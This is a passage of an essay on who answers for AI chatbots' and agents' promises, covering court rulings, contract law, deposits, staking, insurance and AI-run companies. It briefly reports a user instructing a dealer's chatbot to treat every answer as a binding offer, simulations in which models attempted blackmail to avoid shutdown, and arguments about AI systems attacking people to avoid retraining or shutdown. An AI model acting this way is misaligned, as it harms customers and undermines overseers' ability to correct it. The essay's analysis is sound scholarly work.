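Only the first of these applies to every chatbot, and it does not rule out a company speaking through a machine it uses as a tool. The other three would be much harder for a shop to rely on if it put its chatbot in charge of refunds, connected it to the payment system and told customers to use it.

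The user also claimed that the false information had harmed him because he had missed a chance to apply and had spent time and money checking facts and pursuing his rights. The court classed the chatbot as a service, so he had to prove fault. Under strict liability for defective products he would not have had to, but the court thought strict liability unsuitable. It reasoned that a general chatbot has no specific purpose or workable quality standard, that its words aren't normally highly dangerous, and that its provider can't foresee or control them well enough. Strict liability might also hold back the industry.

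The court then said that a careful provider must screen strictly for illegal content, warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, and use the industry's usual methods to improve accuracy. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, explains in the newspaper that the provider must succeed in keeping out illegal content but need only take reasonable measures to ensure accuracy. This provider had put warnings on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat interface. It also used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model consults documents before answering. The user lost on the remaining points too, because he had no evidence of a loss and the court found that the error hadn't influenced his application.

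### Dr Rick and Dr Nick

Two doctors known as Dr Rick and Dr Nick run Aesthetify, a German company that offers cosmetic treatments. In April 2025 somebody asked the chatbot on its website whether the two doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It replied that they were and offered an appointment, although neither had completed specialist training. In later answers the chatbot called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and "aesthetic treatments", which aren't recognised specialist titles in Germany.

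A consumer association demanded that Aesthetify promise to stop making these claims and accept a penalty if it broke the promise. The company switched the chatbot off, instructed it to answer such questions neutrally, and added a filter that blocked the German word for a medical specialist, but refused to make the promise. In German unfair-competition law, one violation creates a presumption that the business will repeat it, and usually only a promise backed by a penalty removes that presumption. The filter had made another false answer unlikely, but the association still had no promise it could enforce, so it sued.

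On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against Aesthetify in a case brought by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, which has published the judgment. The court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own commercial conduct. Aesthetify had argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that no human decided on the individual answers. The court replied that the company had set the limits within which the chatbot worked, and had shown its control by correcting the problem so easily. It compared the chatbot to software that draws up contracts without human involvement. In 2021 Germany's Federal Court of Justice had treated such software as a means by which the company behind it acted.

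Aesthetify also said that an outside developer had trained the chatbot entirely on the company's own accurate material. The court held that the company was responsible for its contractor. It added that even if only reasonable care were required, Aesthetify should have foreseen that patients would ask about qualifications and that the chatbot might invent an answer.

Aesthetify's last argument was that everyone knows AI makes mistakes. The court knew of no such general distrust, and thought that many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's because they believe machines make fewer mistakes. It added that Aesthetify would hardly have installed a chatbot if customers didn't believe its answers. The court did not decide whether a company is also liable for false statements that a user provokes with leading questions.

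If Aesthetify culpably repeats the claims, it faces a fine of up to €250,000 each time, or its managing directors face detention. It also had to pay the association €260 for the original warning. No patient had to prove that she had believed the chatbot or lost money, and none received anything. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the judgment wasn't final in June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

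### Why the results differ

Much of the difference comes from what the chatbots were used for. Air Canada and Aesthetify used theirs to tell customers about their own fares and doctors, information the companies could check in advance. The Chinese assistant answered questions about almost anything, including a university with no connection to its provider. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, concludes from several Chinese rulings that greater control and commercial benefit bring a higher duty. A Chinese shop with its own refund chatbot might therefore have a weaker defence than the assistant's provider had.

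The setting can't explain everything, because the provider itself would have paid the 100,000 yuan. The promise was also unusual. Businesses routinely refund the price of an appliance, but they don't usually offer a large sum to anyone who catches them in a mistake. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* mentions a similar case, in which an AI offered a security guard 100,000 yuan for his poetry and proposed a date for signing, but the deal never happened.

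The claimants also had to prove different things. The Hangzhou claimant had to prove fault, whereas in Hamm fault matters only if Aesthetify breaks the order and the association seeks a fine. Moffatt had to prove negligence, but the tribunal required rather little evidence of it. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may in effect be making companies strictly liable for what chatbots say on their websites. That is a fair description of Hamm, but Moffatt's case was a small claim against an airline that barely defended itself, so it is weak evidence of a general trend.

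Moffatt also had a screenshot and the price of two tickets, while the Chinese user had no evidence of any loss. If the user had paid for a room near the non-existent campus, he could have proved a loss, but the court would still have found that the provider had taken enough care.

None of the three decisions enforced a chatbot's promise as a contract. Only the Hangzhou court had to consider whether a chatbot's promise was binding, and it held that the promise was not.

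### Contracts that nobody read

Contract law has accepted automated dealing for decades. The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 is a model statute that nearly every state has adopted. Under section 14, in the Ohio version reproduced by Trellis, two parties' electronic agents can make a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did, and an electronic agent can make one with a person. A shop therefore can't escape a contract merely because no employee read its chatbot's message. But section 14 leaves the terms to ordinary contract law and doesn't settle whether a particular sentence was an offer or an obvious mistake.

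The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (UNCITRAL, 2025), which the United Nations' trade law commission wrote for countries to adopt, goes further. Unless the parties have agreed on another method, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. A court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its limits and who benefited. In the refund example, the shop did all three. It can't deny that the action was its own just because the result was unexpected, though other law determines what it owes.

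An optional article protects operators from some actions they didn't expect their systems to take. The customer may not rely on the chatbot's action if the shop couldn't reasonably have expected it and she knew or should have known that the shop didn't expect it. A shop should expect its chatbot to offer $400 for a $400 appliance. If the chatbot offered $40,000, the shop could probably show that both conditions were met.

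Businesses can also settle such matters by agreement. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) provides standard terms for this, although the European Law Institute had not adopted them as of the May 2026 version.

When software makes a contract, it is harder to decide who knew about a mistake. The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2*. The trading firm B2C2 had programmed its software to offer the cryptocurrency ether at 10 bitcoin, about 250 times the market price, if Quoine's exchange ran short of orders. In April 2017 a fault at the exchange caused such a shortage and also made the exchange's system buy ether for two other traders, who paid B2C2's price. Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued it for breach of contract and won.

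The majority held that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's, from when he wrote the program until the software made the contract. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only somebody making a mistake would ever accept the price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. The trades stood because he had chosen the price mainly to protect his firm if something unexpected happened. The judges also thought the traders were mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the contracts.

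This reasoning covers only deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* considers systems that don't. Nobody chooses the individual sentences that a language model produces, so its programmers' intentions may reveal little about a particular contract.

What people learn later could be more useful evidence. Suppose a customer's shopping agent finds that a shop's chatbot will agree to refund the same order twice. If the customer notices and lets the agent continue, a court could apply the Singapore judges' approach and find that the customer knew of the mistake and was exploiting it.

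### Exceeding authority

Suppose the shop had limited its chatbot to refunds of $200, but the software that enforced the limit failed and the $400 promise reached the customer. If an employee had made the promise, the shop would normally be bound under the doctrine of apparent authority, as long as the shop's own conduct had led the customer to reasonably believe the employee was authorised to make it. American agency law treats a computer program as a tool, not an agent, so a court might need to adapt the rule. The reason for the rule still applies, because the shop chose to put the chatbot in charge of refunds and the customer had no way to know about the limit.

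A customer is in a weaker position if she should have realised that something was wrong. In December 2023 Chris Bakke told a Californian car dealer's chatbot to agree with whatever customers said and to call each answer a legally binding offer. It then agreed to sell him a Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. No court ruled on the offer, but he could hardly have claimed to think the dealer meant it. BMW Toronto's chatbot, by contrast, offered a believable price for a used car.

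Even if the promise doesn't bind the shop, the message can still have legal effects. According to an article published by Mondaq, a chatbot's statement may mislead a customer without changing any contract, or cause her to miss a deadline. Under US credit card rules, for example, notice of a billing error must generally be in writing and reach the card company's designated address within 60 days. A customer who tells the company's chatbot about a missing refund may think she has started a dispute when she hasn't.

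### What disclaimers achieve

A warning that answers may be wrong makes it less reasonable to rely on them and can help show that the provider was careful. It did both in Hangzhou, but it is likely to protect a shop less if the shop's chatbot greets the customer by name and gives her a date for her refund. The Mondaq article argues that courts should weigh a disclaimer together with the rest of the design, including how hard it is to reach a person.

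A shop could instead state in its terms that its chatbot can't make binding promises. To be sure customers saw this, the shop would have to put it beside the promise: "You will have your $400 refund by Friday. This is not a commitment." Few shops would want to send that message. If they hide the term in a long document, consumer law may not let them rely on it. Under the EU's rules on unfair terms, a term may be unfair if it limits a business's duty to honour its agents' commitments. Courts have not yet settled whether a chatbot counts as an agent for this purpose.

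Neither kind of disclaimer can take away rights the customer has by law. In the original example her appliance was faulty, so in many countries she may be entitled to a refund whatever the chatbot wrote, although the shop may be allowed to try a repair or replacement first. The chatbot's message shows that the shop chose to refund her and agreed on an amount and a date. She can claim the $400 without proving that she relied on the message or that anyone was careless.

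If the shop pays a week late, she may be entitled to interest, about 38 cents at 5% a year. She could claim for a lost holiday booking only if the shop should have foreseen the loss. Her claim would be stronger if she had told the chatbot why she needed the money by Friday, because a shop that is responsible for what its chatbot writes should find it hard to deny receiving what customers write to the chatbot.

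### When several parties share responsibility

Liability gives the shop something to lose, and contractual liability also gives the customer a right to what she was promised. Both effects depend on finding the right defendant. The shop may blame the made-up refund on the developer's model, the developer may blame it on the shop's unclear instructions, and both may blame it on the customer's questions. She can't see how the system was configured, and finding out whose mistake it was could easily cost more than $400.

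The best reply is to let her claim from the operator and leave the operator to recover from the others. The Hamm court did much the same when it refused to let Aesthetify blame its contractor. *A chatbot gone astray*, a summary by the law firm Härting, describes the chatbot's answers as the conduct of the business that used it. A Californian law of 2025, AB 316, also supports this approach. As DLA Piper explains, it prevents businesses that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and argue that somebody else was also at fault.

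Holding the operator liable may still be unfair to it. The shop can change the chatbot's instructions but not the model's weights, and software suppliers often limit their own liability by contract. The UNCITRAL model law leaves the relationship between shop and supplier to other rules. No reported South African case has tested the matter, but the lawyers Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha warn that a company there may also be exposed through AI systems used by its outside service providers. Still, the shop decided to use the chatbot and could have limited what it promised, while the customer could do neither. If developers never pay for mistakes that shops have to answer for, they have less reason to fix them, unless shops demand better terms or change supplier.

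Suing the developer directly may not secure a refund. New EU product liability rules, which apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, cover software and don't require proof of fault. But they compensate for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a purely financial loss such as a missing $400.

### When the claim is too small

Moffatt waited about 15 months for a decision on $650.88 from a tribunal set up to be quick and cheap. Many people would have given up. Suppose a shop withholds 1,000 refunds of $400 that its chatbot promised, and only 20 customers sue. If all 20 win their refunds plus $125 each in fees, the shop pays them $10,500 and keeps the $392,000 it owes the others, so ignoring the chatbot's promises is cheaper than keeping them.

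Consumer associations and regulators can change this calculation. In Hamm, an association sued without identifying a patient who had lost money, and the possible fines are far larger than most individual claims. Such a case can make a business control its chatbot, but it may not compensate customers. Group actions can compensate them, though many American companies require customers to accept individual arbitration.

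The customer's card company may be more useful than any of these. Card schemes generally let customers dispute a payment when a merchant agreed to a refund and didn't process it, and a signed receipt for the promise would be good evidence. This works well for fixed sums she paid by card, but is little help if a chatbot's bad advice cost her a day's wages.

### When nobody can find the operator

An AI agent might sell repairs under an invented name from a rented server, take $400 in advance and disappear. The customer would have a valid claim against whoever deployed it, but wouldn't know whom to sue. Even if the customer identified the operator, it might be a company on another continent, or one that its owner has already closed.

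Marketplaces and payment companies can often find operators when customers can't. Lawmakers could require these companies to check who is behind each agent, and to compensate customers if they let an agent trade without identifying its operator. This would give businesses with money a reason to exclude untraceable agents, although honest operators would probably pay for the checks through higher fees. The rule wouldn't help customers who dealt with an agent outside any marketplace and paid in cryptocurrency.

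Tracing the operator isn't enough if it has no money. A court can order the company to pay $400, but the customer will collect nothing unless an insurer covers the debt or somebody set the money aside before the agent made its promise.

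## Deposits, insurance and legal personality

Landlords take deposits because a tenant who has moved away can be hard to find and may have no money. The operator of an AI agent could pay a deposit for the same reasons. If the agent sells repairs, the operator might leave $800 with a marketplace. The marketplace would return the money once the work was done, or use it to pay the customer if the operator took her payment and vanished.

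### How large the deposit has to be

Suppose the shop can save $400 by breaking its chatbot's promise of a refund, and a customer whose refund doesn't come has a 50% chance of making the shop forfeit its deposit. Some customers won't complain, and others won't be able to prove their case. If the deposit is $800, each broken promise costs the shop $400 on average, so it gains nothing. Breaking a promise doesn't pay if

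*p* × *D* ≥ *G*,

where *p* is the chance of forfeiture, *D* is the deposit and *G* is the gain from breaking the promise. The deposit must therefore be at least *G* ÷ *p*. If only one customer in ten would complain successfully, the shop would have to put up $4,000 to back a $400 refund.

A shop can also lose its deposit after keeping its promise. If *q* is the chance of this, the condition becomes (*p* − *q*) × *D* ≥ *G*. When *q* is 10%, the shop needs a deposit of $1,000. If honest and dishonest shops lost their deposits equally often, no deposit would make keeping a promise more profitable than breaking it.

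A single deposit can't back an unlimited number of promises. If a shop uses the same $800 to back 50 promised refunds totaling $20,000 and breaks every promise at once, it keeps the $20,000 and loses at most $800. It needs a separate $800 for each open promise, or $40,000 in total. A marketplace could enforce this by counting the open promises and blocking a new one unless the shop had another $800 free.

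Tying up $40,000 that could earn 5% elsewhere costs the shop $2,000 a year. If each promise ties up $800 for five days, the same money can back 3,650 promises a year, at about 55 cents each. Tying up $800 for a ten-year guarantee would cost $400, as much as the promise is worth. Deposits therefore suit promises that fall due soon.

### Whose behaviour the money changes

A deposit motivates whoever owns the money, but that person can act on that motive only if they also control the agent's configuration. A shop that stands to lose $800 can install a checker, lower the chatbot's limit or connect the payment tool. The chatbot loses nothing, and its next reply will be the same unless somebody changes its instructions, tools or weights. If an investor lends the shop the $800, the shop risks nothing either, so the investor needs a right to inspect the chatbot or to recover the loss from the shop.

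The shop could mention the deposit in the chatbot's instructions. The models in Shi and colleagues' games pursued the payouts their prompts described, so a model might well take a deposit into account. But it would be responding to the instruction, and describing an imaginary deposit might work just as well.

A deposit can also create an obligation if the shop agrees in writing that the customer may claim the money when a refund doesn't come. The shop itself makes this promise, so a court can enforce it regardless of the chatbot's legal status.

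### Staking in agent registries

Blockchain developers call such a deposit a stake, and its forfeiture slashing. The Ethereum blockchain relies on stakes for its security. People who run the computers that confirm its transactions lock up some of its currency, and lose part of it if their computers sign two conflicting versions of the ledger. This works well because the two signatures prove the offence, so nobody has to judge it.

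Agents' promises are harder to police. Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, the standard that ties an agent's identity to a wallet address, lets developers choose how others can trust their agents. The options include client feedback, cryptographic proofs, secure hardware and stake-secured re-execution, in which checkers with money at risk rerun a job. An agent can therefore be registered without anyone putting up a deposit, and any money at risk may be the checker's rather than the agent's.

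A related standard, ERC-8183, handles payment through escrow. As Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli explain in *Tempting the Agent* (2026), a client pays for a job in advance, the agent submits its work, and an evaluator decides whether the agent gets the money or the client gets it back. The money comes from the client, so an agent that does the job badly loses only its fee. If a bad repair floods a customer's kitchen, escrow can return the $400 she paid for the repair, but it doesn't cover the flood damage.

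*AI-Governed Agent Architecture for Web-Trustworthy Tokenization of Alternative Assets* (2025) proposes a system in which AI agents check assets before anyone sells digital shares in them. Each important agent would itself post a deposit on joining and could earn a small fee for good work. An agent that lost its whole deposit might have to post a new one and pass another review before returning. The design allows deposits in the system's own tokens, which is risky because the scandal a deposit was meant to cover could also make the tokens' price collapse.

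Gatta and colleagues model an agent that can steal its customers' money and start again under a new name. Scaled to an agent that handles $10,000 of business in each period, their baseline figures give it $600 in fees if it is honest. If it steals, it gets $7,000 but spends $500 on starting again. Leaving aside future income and the costs of good work and of locking up money, theft stops being profitable when the stake reaches $5,900. In the model, a thief always loses its stake. If it lost the stake only half the time, the stake would have to be $11,800, more than all the business the agent handles in a period.

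An agent that values future income has another reason to be honest. If it values each period's income at 95% of the previous period's, fees of $600 a period are worth $12,000, far more than it could steal. At 90% they are worth only $6,000, and an agent without a stake does better by stealing. In the simplest version of the model, in which reputation changes very slowly, an agent with these values would stay honest while it handled less than about $4,500 of business and steal once it handled more. A good reputation can make an agent more dangerous because customers trust it with more money, so a marketplace that reduced the stakes of agents with good records could be making a mistake.

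Stakes also make honest work less profitable. In the same simple version, a larger stake never gives more agents a reason to steal, as long as honest work is still profitable after the cost of locking up the money. Gatta and colleagues leave open what happens when it isn't. They suggest paying agents a return on their stakes, which would reduce that cost.

### Who decides that a promise was broken

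A deposit scheme needs a way to decide when the deposit is forfeit. In the *ERC-8004* discussion on the Ethereum Magicians forum, one participant describes four ways to decide a similar question, when to release money from escrow. A group of voters can approve the work, a third party trusted by both sides can rerun the job, the seller can supply proof that it ran the job on secure hardware, or the seller can receive the money by default after a fixed time unless the buyer objects.

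A developer in the *ERC-8004* thread describes a system called AgentChain, in which the client pays into escrow and the worker agent locks up collateral and returns a result. Anyone can then challenge the result for a limited time. If someone does, the two sides compare their records of the computation at several points to find the stretch in which they first disagree. They repeat this within that stretch until a single step remains, which takes 11 rounds for four billion steps. A proof of that step settles the dispute, and the loser forfeits its money.

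This method can show whether a computer carried out a calculation correctly, but only if the same calculation always gives the same result. Another participant in the *ERC-8004* thread objects that an agent given the same website request twice will almost never build the same site. Developers can remove some of that randomness. But even if a chatbot's calculation were perfectly repeatable, rerunning it wouldn't show whether the $400 refund it promised had reached the customer's card.

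A person with the customer's receipt and the bank's records could decide the question in minutes. Most customers will get their refunds, so it is cheapest to return the deposit to the shop unless someone objects. A shorter time limit for objections requires a larger deposit. If customers have only three days to object, many will miss the deadline, *p* will fall, and $800 will no longer be enough. The customer should receive her $400 from the deposit, but neither she nor the judge should get the rest, because whoever did would profit from a false finding.

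There is little evidence yet on whether stakes keep agents honest. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites one study that found many ERC-8004 registrations were placeholders rather than active agents, and another that found plenty of registrations but little activity behind most of them. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), which examines the registries on three blockchains, notes that ERC-8004 records feedback but leaves others to combine it into a judgment. The standard also has no incident register, which a participant in the *ERC-8004* thread considers out of scope because failures already appear as bad feedback or failed validation.

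### What insurance covers

A deposit ties up the shop's own money to cover a breach that may never happen. With insurance, many businesses each pay a smaller sum, the premium, and the insurer covers the losses some of them suffer.

Some insurers now cover AI errors. *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (Financial Times, 2025) describes a policy from the start-up Armilla, underwritten at Lloyd's of London. The policy pays damages and legal fees if a customer or another third party sues a company over an AI tool that performed worse than expected. Suppose the shop's chatbot answered 95% of test questions correctly when the insurer assessed it. If its accuracy had fallen to 85% by the time it misstated the returns policy, the shop could claim. If its accuracy was still 95%, the mistake would fall within the expected error rate, and the shop might have to pay the customer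 itself.

Ordinary business policies may not help. General liability insurance mainly covers injury and property damage, so it wouldn't normally pay for a missing $400. Since January 2026, standard wording from Verisk, whose forms many American insurers use, has also let insurers exclude claims arising from generative AI. Professional liability insurance can cover bad advice, but at least one insurer, W. R. Berkley, has drafted a broad AI exclusion for that coverage too.

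Policies also commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing and money that the business owes. An insurer might pay for a holiday booking that a customer lost because the chatbot misled her, but not for the $400 the shop owes her for an appliance that is back in its warehouse. Otherwise the shop could keep her money and have its insurer pay the refund.

Insurance premiums can give a shop a financial reason to reduce its chatbot's errors. If the chatbot makes 10,000 promises a year and 1% of them cause a loss of $400 each, the losses come to $40,000. An insurer that adds a quarter for its costs and profit charges $50,000. A checker that cut the error rate to 0.4% would reduce the losses to $16,000 and the premium to $20,000, so it would be worth up to $30,000 a year to the shop. But the insurer has to know that the checker is running. If it charges every shop $50,000, a shop that installs a checker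 pays for it while the insurer keeps the savings.

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when somebody else will bear the loss. *On Moral Hazard and Insurance* (Steven Shavell, 1979) showed that insurers can reduce it by observing how careful their customers are or by having customers bear part of each loss. Moral hazard can be serious. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia, 2004) found that American laws requiring motor insurance reduced the number of uninsured drivers but led to more road deaths.

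An AI insurer could watch its customers more closely than a motor insurer can, because a chatbot's logs can record everything it says. But insurers might not use this access. In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue that insurers often have too little information, and too little to gain, to make their customers much safer. AI insurers could also face many losses at once, because most agent products rely on a few model families. One faulty update could cause thousands of insured chatbots to make the same mistake in the same week.

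A surety bond leaves more of the cost with the shop. A surety company promises to pay the customer if the shop doesn't, and then recovers the money from the shop. The shop doesn't have to lock up the full amount, and the surety company has good reason to check the shop's finances first. California requires licensed building contractors to have a $25,000 bond. Like a single $800 deposit, that fixed sum can be too small, because a contractor can owe its customers far more.

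### The slave's fund and the arrested ship

Roman masters often had enslaved people run businesses for them. The law treated slaves as property, so a slave could own nothing and his creditors couldn't sue him, even though he understood a promise as well as anyone. A master could let a slave manage a fund called a *peculium*, which legally remained the master's. A merchant who sold wine to the slave on credit could sue the master, and the amount the merchant could recover depended on the master's part in the business.

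| The master's part | What the creditor could claim |
|---|---|
| He let the slave manage a fund | Up to the value of the fund, less what the slave owed the master |
| He knew the slave was trading with it | A fair share of the trading stock, with no priority for the master |
| He gained from the deal | Up to the amount he gained |
| He appointed the slave to run the business, or authorised the deal | The whole debt |

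Ugo Pagallo suggests a digital version in *The Laws of Robots* (2013). The owner of a machine would set aside a fund for its dealings. People who dealt with the machine could claim against the fund, and the owner wouldn't risk everything he had.

The refund chatbot is most like a slave whom a Roman master had appointed to run a shop, and that master was liable for the whole debt. Limiting the customer's claim to a fund would leave her worse off than she is now, because courts already hold operators liable. Such a fund, or *peculium*, is more useful for an agent whose owner leaves it to trade on its own account, as long as creditors can find out how much the fund contains.

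*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) considers the case of an AI system that earns enough to pay for its servers and is still running years after its owner's death. If it harms somebody, the victim has no one to sue. Maritime law has long dealt with absent owners by letting claimants sue the ship. A court can have the ship arrested and, if the owner doesn't settle the claim, sell it to pay the judgment. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could similarly seize an AI system's operating capital or "arrest" its software.

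On one view, personhood is a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can divide up as it finds useful. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 without claiming that it was conscious. A legislature could likewise make an AI system answerable for debts without giving it a vote.

Courts have sometimes treated a ship as the offender. In 1844 the US Supreme Court upheld the forfeiture of the *Malek Adhel*, whose captain had attacked other ships, even though its owners were innocent. English judges now treat the shipowners as the real defendants, as the House of Lords ruled in the *Indian Grace* litigation in 1997. Owners usually get an arrested ship released by putting up security, so the ship works much like a deposit.

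Arresting a ship is effective because the ship is valuable, can be in only one port at a time and has an owner who wants it back. If a court arrested an AI agent, its operator could run a copy on another server the same afternoon. Seizing the agent's money is more promising, although the court would need the help of a bank or payment company, or the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet. If the agent really has no owner, the money can compensate the victim, but no person loses it, so the seizure can deter future harm only if the agent itself adjusts its behaviour to keep its money.

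### Companies run by AI systems

Arbel and colleagues think AI agents can be made to respond in this way. They propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that people own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. Its owners would have to disclose their identities, and a change of ownership would take effect only once it was publicly recorded.

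An AI manager would receive the company's master key and could issue keys with narrower powers to other AI systems. One key might only let a system look up prices, while another might let it spend up to $100. Banks and customers would check each signature and its limits against a national registry. Anything signed with a valid key would count as the A-corp's act, even if the system that used the key had aims of its own. If an A-corp promised a customer a refund, she could therefore sue the company without finding out which copy of which model had written to her.

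An A-corp's owners would normally lose only what they had invested. Arbel and colleagues would keep the existing exceptions that let courts make owners pay more if they gave the company too little money, mixed its money with their own or used it for fraud. The A-corp wouldn't shield people who told an agent to do wrong or built it carelessly.

Arbel and colleagues also expect ownership of resources to turn a loose collection of AI systems into a stable agent that the law can deter. Whatever its goal, an AI agent needs computing power to run and often money to act. If an A-corp owns both, its manager has reason to be careful about who can use them. Arbel and colleagues imagine one copy of a model told to book a flight to Istanbul and another told to book one to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul copy holds the master key, it won't let the Copenhagen copy spend the travel budget freely. It might let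 the Copenhagen copy book a car to the airport, and give it wider powers later if their aims prove compatible.

Managers will sometimes trust the wrong system. An A-corp whose controllers have conflicting aims will probably waste its money until it can no longer pay for computing power and stops running. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to pursue fairly consistent aims and to take precautions to avoid paying damages, which would leave them less money for those aims. This would produce the thick identity that the law needs without anyone having to work out a model's goals from its weights.

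The comparison with human companies supports only part of this. Competition removes some badly run companies, but it can take years, and people inside successful companies still steal from them. Competition also rewards whatever makes money, so if customers recover only one in fifty of the refunds that dishonest A-corps withhold, those A-corps may outlast the honest ones. A-corps, like anyone who has posted a deposit, would therefore have reason to obey the law only where breaking it cost them more than they gained.

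Arbel and colleagues don't expect enough people to register voluntarily. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car had no chance to check the car's credentials beforehand, and buyers of illegal goods don't want to see credentials. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law eventually to require agents that deal with the public to be registered, and businesses to check that they are.

### Rights as a reason to keep agreements

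An A-corp has human owners. In an earlier paper, *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, two of the three scholars behind the A-corp proposal, argued that capable AI systems should have their own rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm.

Salib and Goldstein begin with AI systems whose aims conflict with people's. People may want to switch such a system off or retrain it, and the system may be able to harm them first. Each side then does best by attacking, although both would be better off at peace. A promise of peace doesn't help, because either side can break it. Salib and Goldstein argue that trade makes peace more valuable to both sides, and that trade requires enforceable agreements.

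Suppose an AI system earns $100 a month for research and could steal $1,000 from its client. If its owner can take its earnings at any time, the system has no secure income to lose by stealing, so stealing looks better. If the system has a legal right to keep and spend its earnings, and expects to work for more than ten months, honesty pays better. Without the right to sue, it also couldn't safely do a month's work before being paid.

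The argument works only if AI systems expect people to respect their rights, though the systems need not be conscious. A legislature could repeal those rights next year, but Salib and Goldstein can answer that people who profit from trading with AI systems would have reason to keep the rights in place. The argument is weaker for the systems people would have most reason to fear, which are those powerful enough to take more by force than they could earn by trade.

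Property rights could also affect whether an AI system has any obligations at all. On Rawls's theory, an agent that kept what it earned by being trusted would come closer to having a duty to keep its promises than one whose earnings all went to the shop.

### Empty companies and guarded assets

A company with no assets can make large promises and be unable to pay when it breaks them. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian hit by a New York taxi sued a man who allegedly ran his taxis through ten companies, most with two cabs each and only the minimum insurance of $10,000 per cab. The state's highest court held that inadequate insurance alone did not make him personally liable. An operator could set up A-corps the same way and let each go bankrupt when its promises fell due.

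Arbel and colleagues reply that courts should be quicker to hold the owners of A-corps liable, and that registering and funding each company costs money. Neither is much help to a customer who is owed $400 and can't afford to investigate the owners. The registry could protect customers better by requiring each A-corp to hold capital in proportion to its outstanding promises and by publishing the amount. Honest newcomers would then need more money to start, but customers could check how much capital backed an A-corp's promises.

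Owners can also take money out of an A-corp after it has made its promises. Roman law let creditors count what a master had fraudulently withdrawn from the *peculium* as if it were still there, and modern law lets creditors recover some transfers made to avoid paying debts. For small claims, keeping the money where the owner can't reach it is more practical.

The owner's power to withdraw everything also undermines the A-corp's effect on the AI manager, because the manager can't count on using the company's assets for its own aims. Arbel and colleagues accept that an owner might take all the profits and close the company. They suggest that an owner whose A-corp was doing well might instead offer the AI systems something like a salary, by letting them spend some of the company's assets on their own aims.

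If the incentives do work, they could make an agent dangerous in other ways. An agent that wants to keep an $800 deposit can pay the refund or discourage the customer from complaining. If it reduced the chance of forfeiture from 50% to 10%, breaking the promise would cost it only $80 on average. Arbel and colleagues cite simulations in which models attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. An agent with a large fortune would have more to protect and could use its wealth to protect it.

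Arbel and colleagues answer that capable agents will seek resources anyway, and that it is better for them to do so where courts can see and confiscate what they own. They add that other A-corps would have an interest in defending the legal order they trade under. This argument is convincing while each A-corp is small compared with the courts and its rivals, which is a reason to limit how much one can own, or to let it grow only as it builds a good record, as Arbel and colleagues say voters could require.

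An AI manager may not treat the company's money as worth keeping. Roman slaves often had a strong reason to look after a *peculium*, because they could hope to buy their freedom with it. Arbel and colleagues think it is enough for an AI system to recognise that its goal requires resources.

Some AI systems have managed money badly. In 2025 Anthropic had a Claude model run a small shop in its office for about a month. The model sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and gave discounts to people who talked it into them, and the shop lost money. Anthropic reported that later models did better. The losses may have come from poor judgment rather than indifference to losing money, but in either case a customer couldn't rely on the threat of a loss to make the model keep its promises. If an A-corp's AI manager doesn't respond to that threat, the A-corp's assets can still compensate the customer,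 but they give the manager no reason to keep its promise.

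## Reputation and punishment directed at the agent

A customer who can't collect anything from an agent or its operator can still warn other people. If enough of them listen, an agent that breaks its promises will get less work than one that keeps them. A marketplace can also suspend the agent, and a developer can retrain or withdraw the model behind it. These measures don't require a deposit or a court, but they help customers only if they change how the agent or its replacement behaves.

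### How a reputation works

Hu and colleagues describe reputation as a loop. Suppose an agent sells repairs through a marketplace. It does a job, the customer rates the work, and the marketplace adds the rating to a record under the agent's name. Later customers use the record to decide whether to hire the agent and how much to pay. The work it gains or loses is its reward or penalty, and each new job produces another rating. Human sellers on eBay with strong records can charge more, and Uber may remove drivers whose ratings fall too low.

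The loop works only if people learn often enough how others have behaved. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, who study the evolution of cooperation, found that reputation can sustain cooperation only if

*q* > *c* ÷ *b*,

where *c* is what it costs to help someone, *b* is what the help is worth to the one who receives it, and *q* is the chance that the helper knows the other's reputation.

Suppose agents check one another's work. Each check costs the checker $10 and is worth $50 to the agent it helps. Helpful agents check for everyone except those they know to be shirkers, so a helpful agent that gives and receives one check makes $40. A shirker spends nothing and gets help unless the helper knows its record. If *q* is the probability that the helper knows, the shirker makes $50 × (1 − *q*) on average. That is $45 when *q* is 10%, which is more than a helpful agent makes, but only $35 when *q*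 is 30%. Shirking and helping are equally profitable when *q* is 20%, which is $10 ÷ $50.

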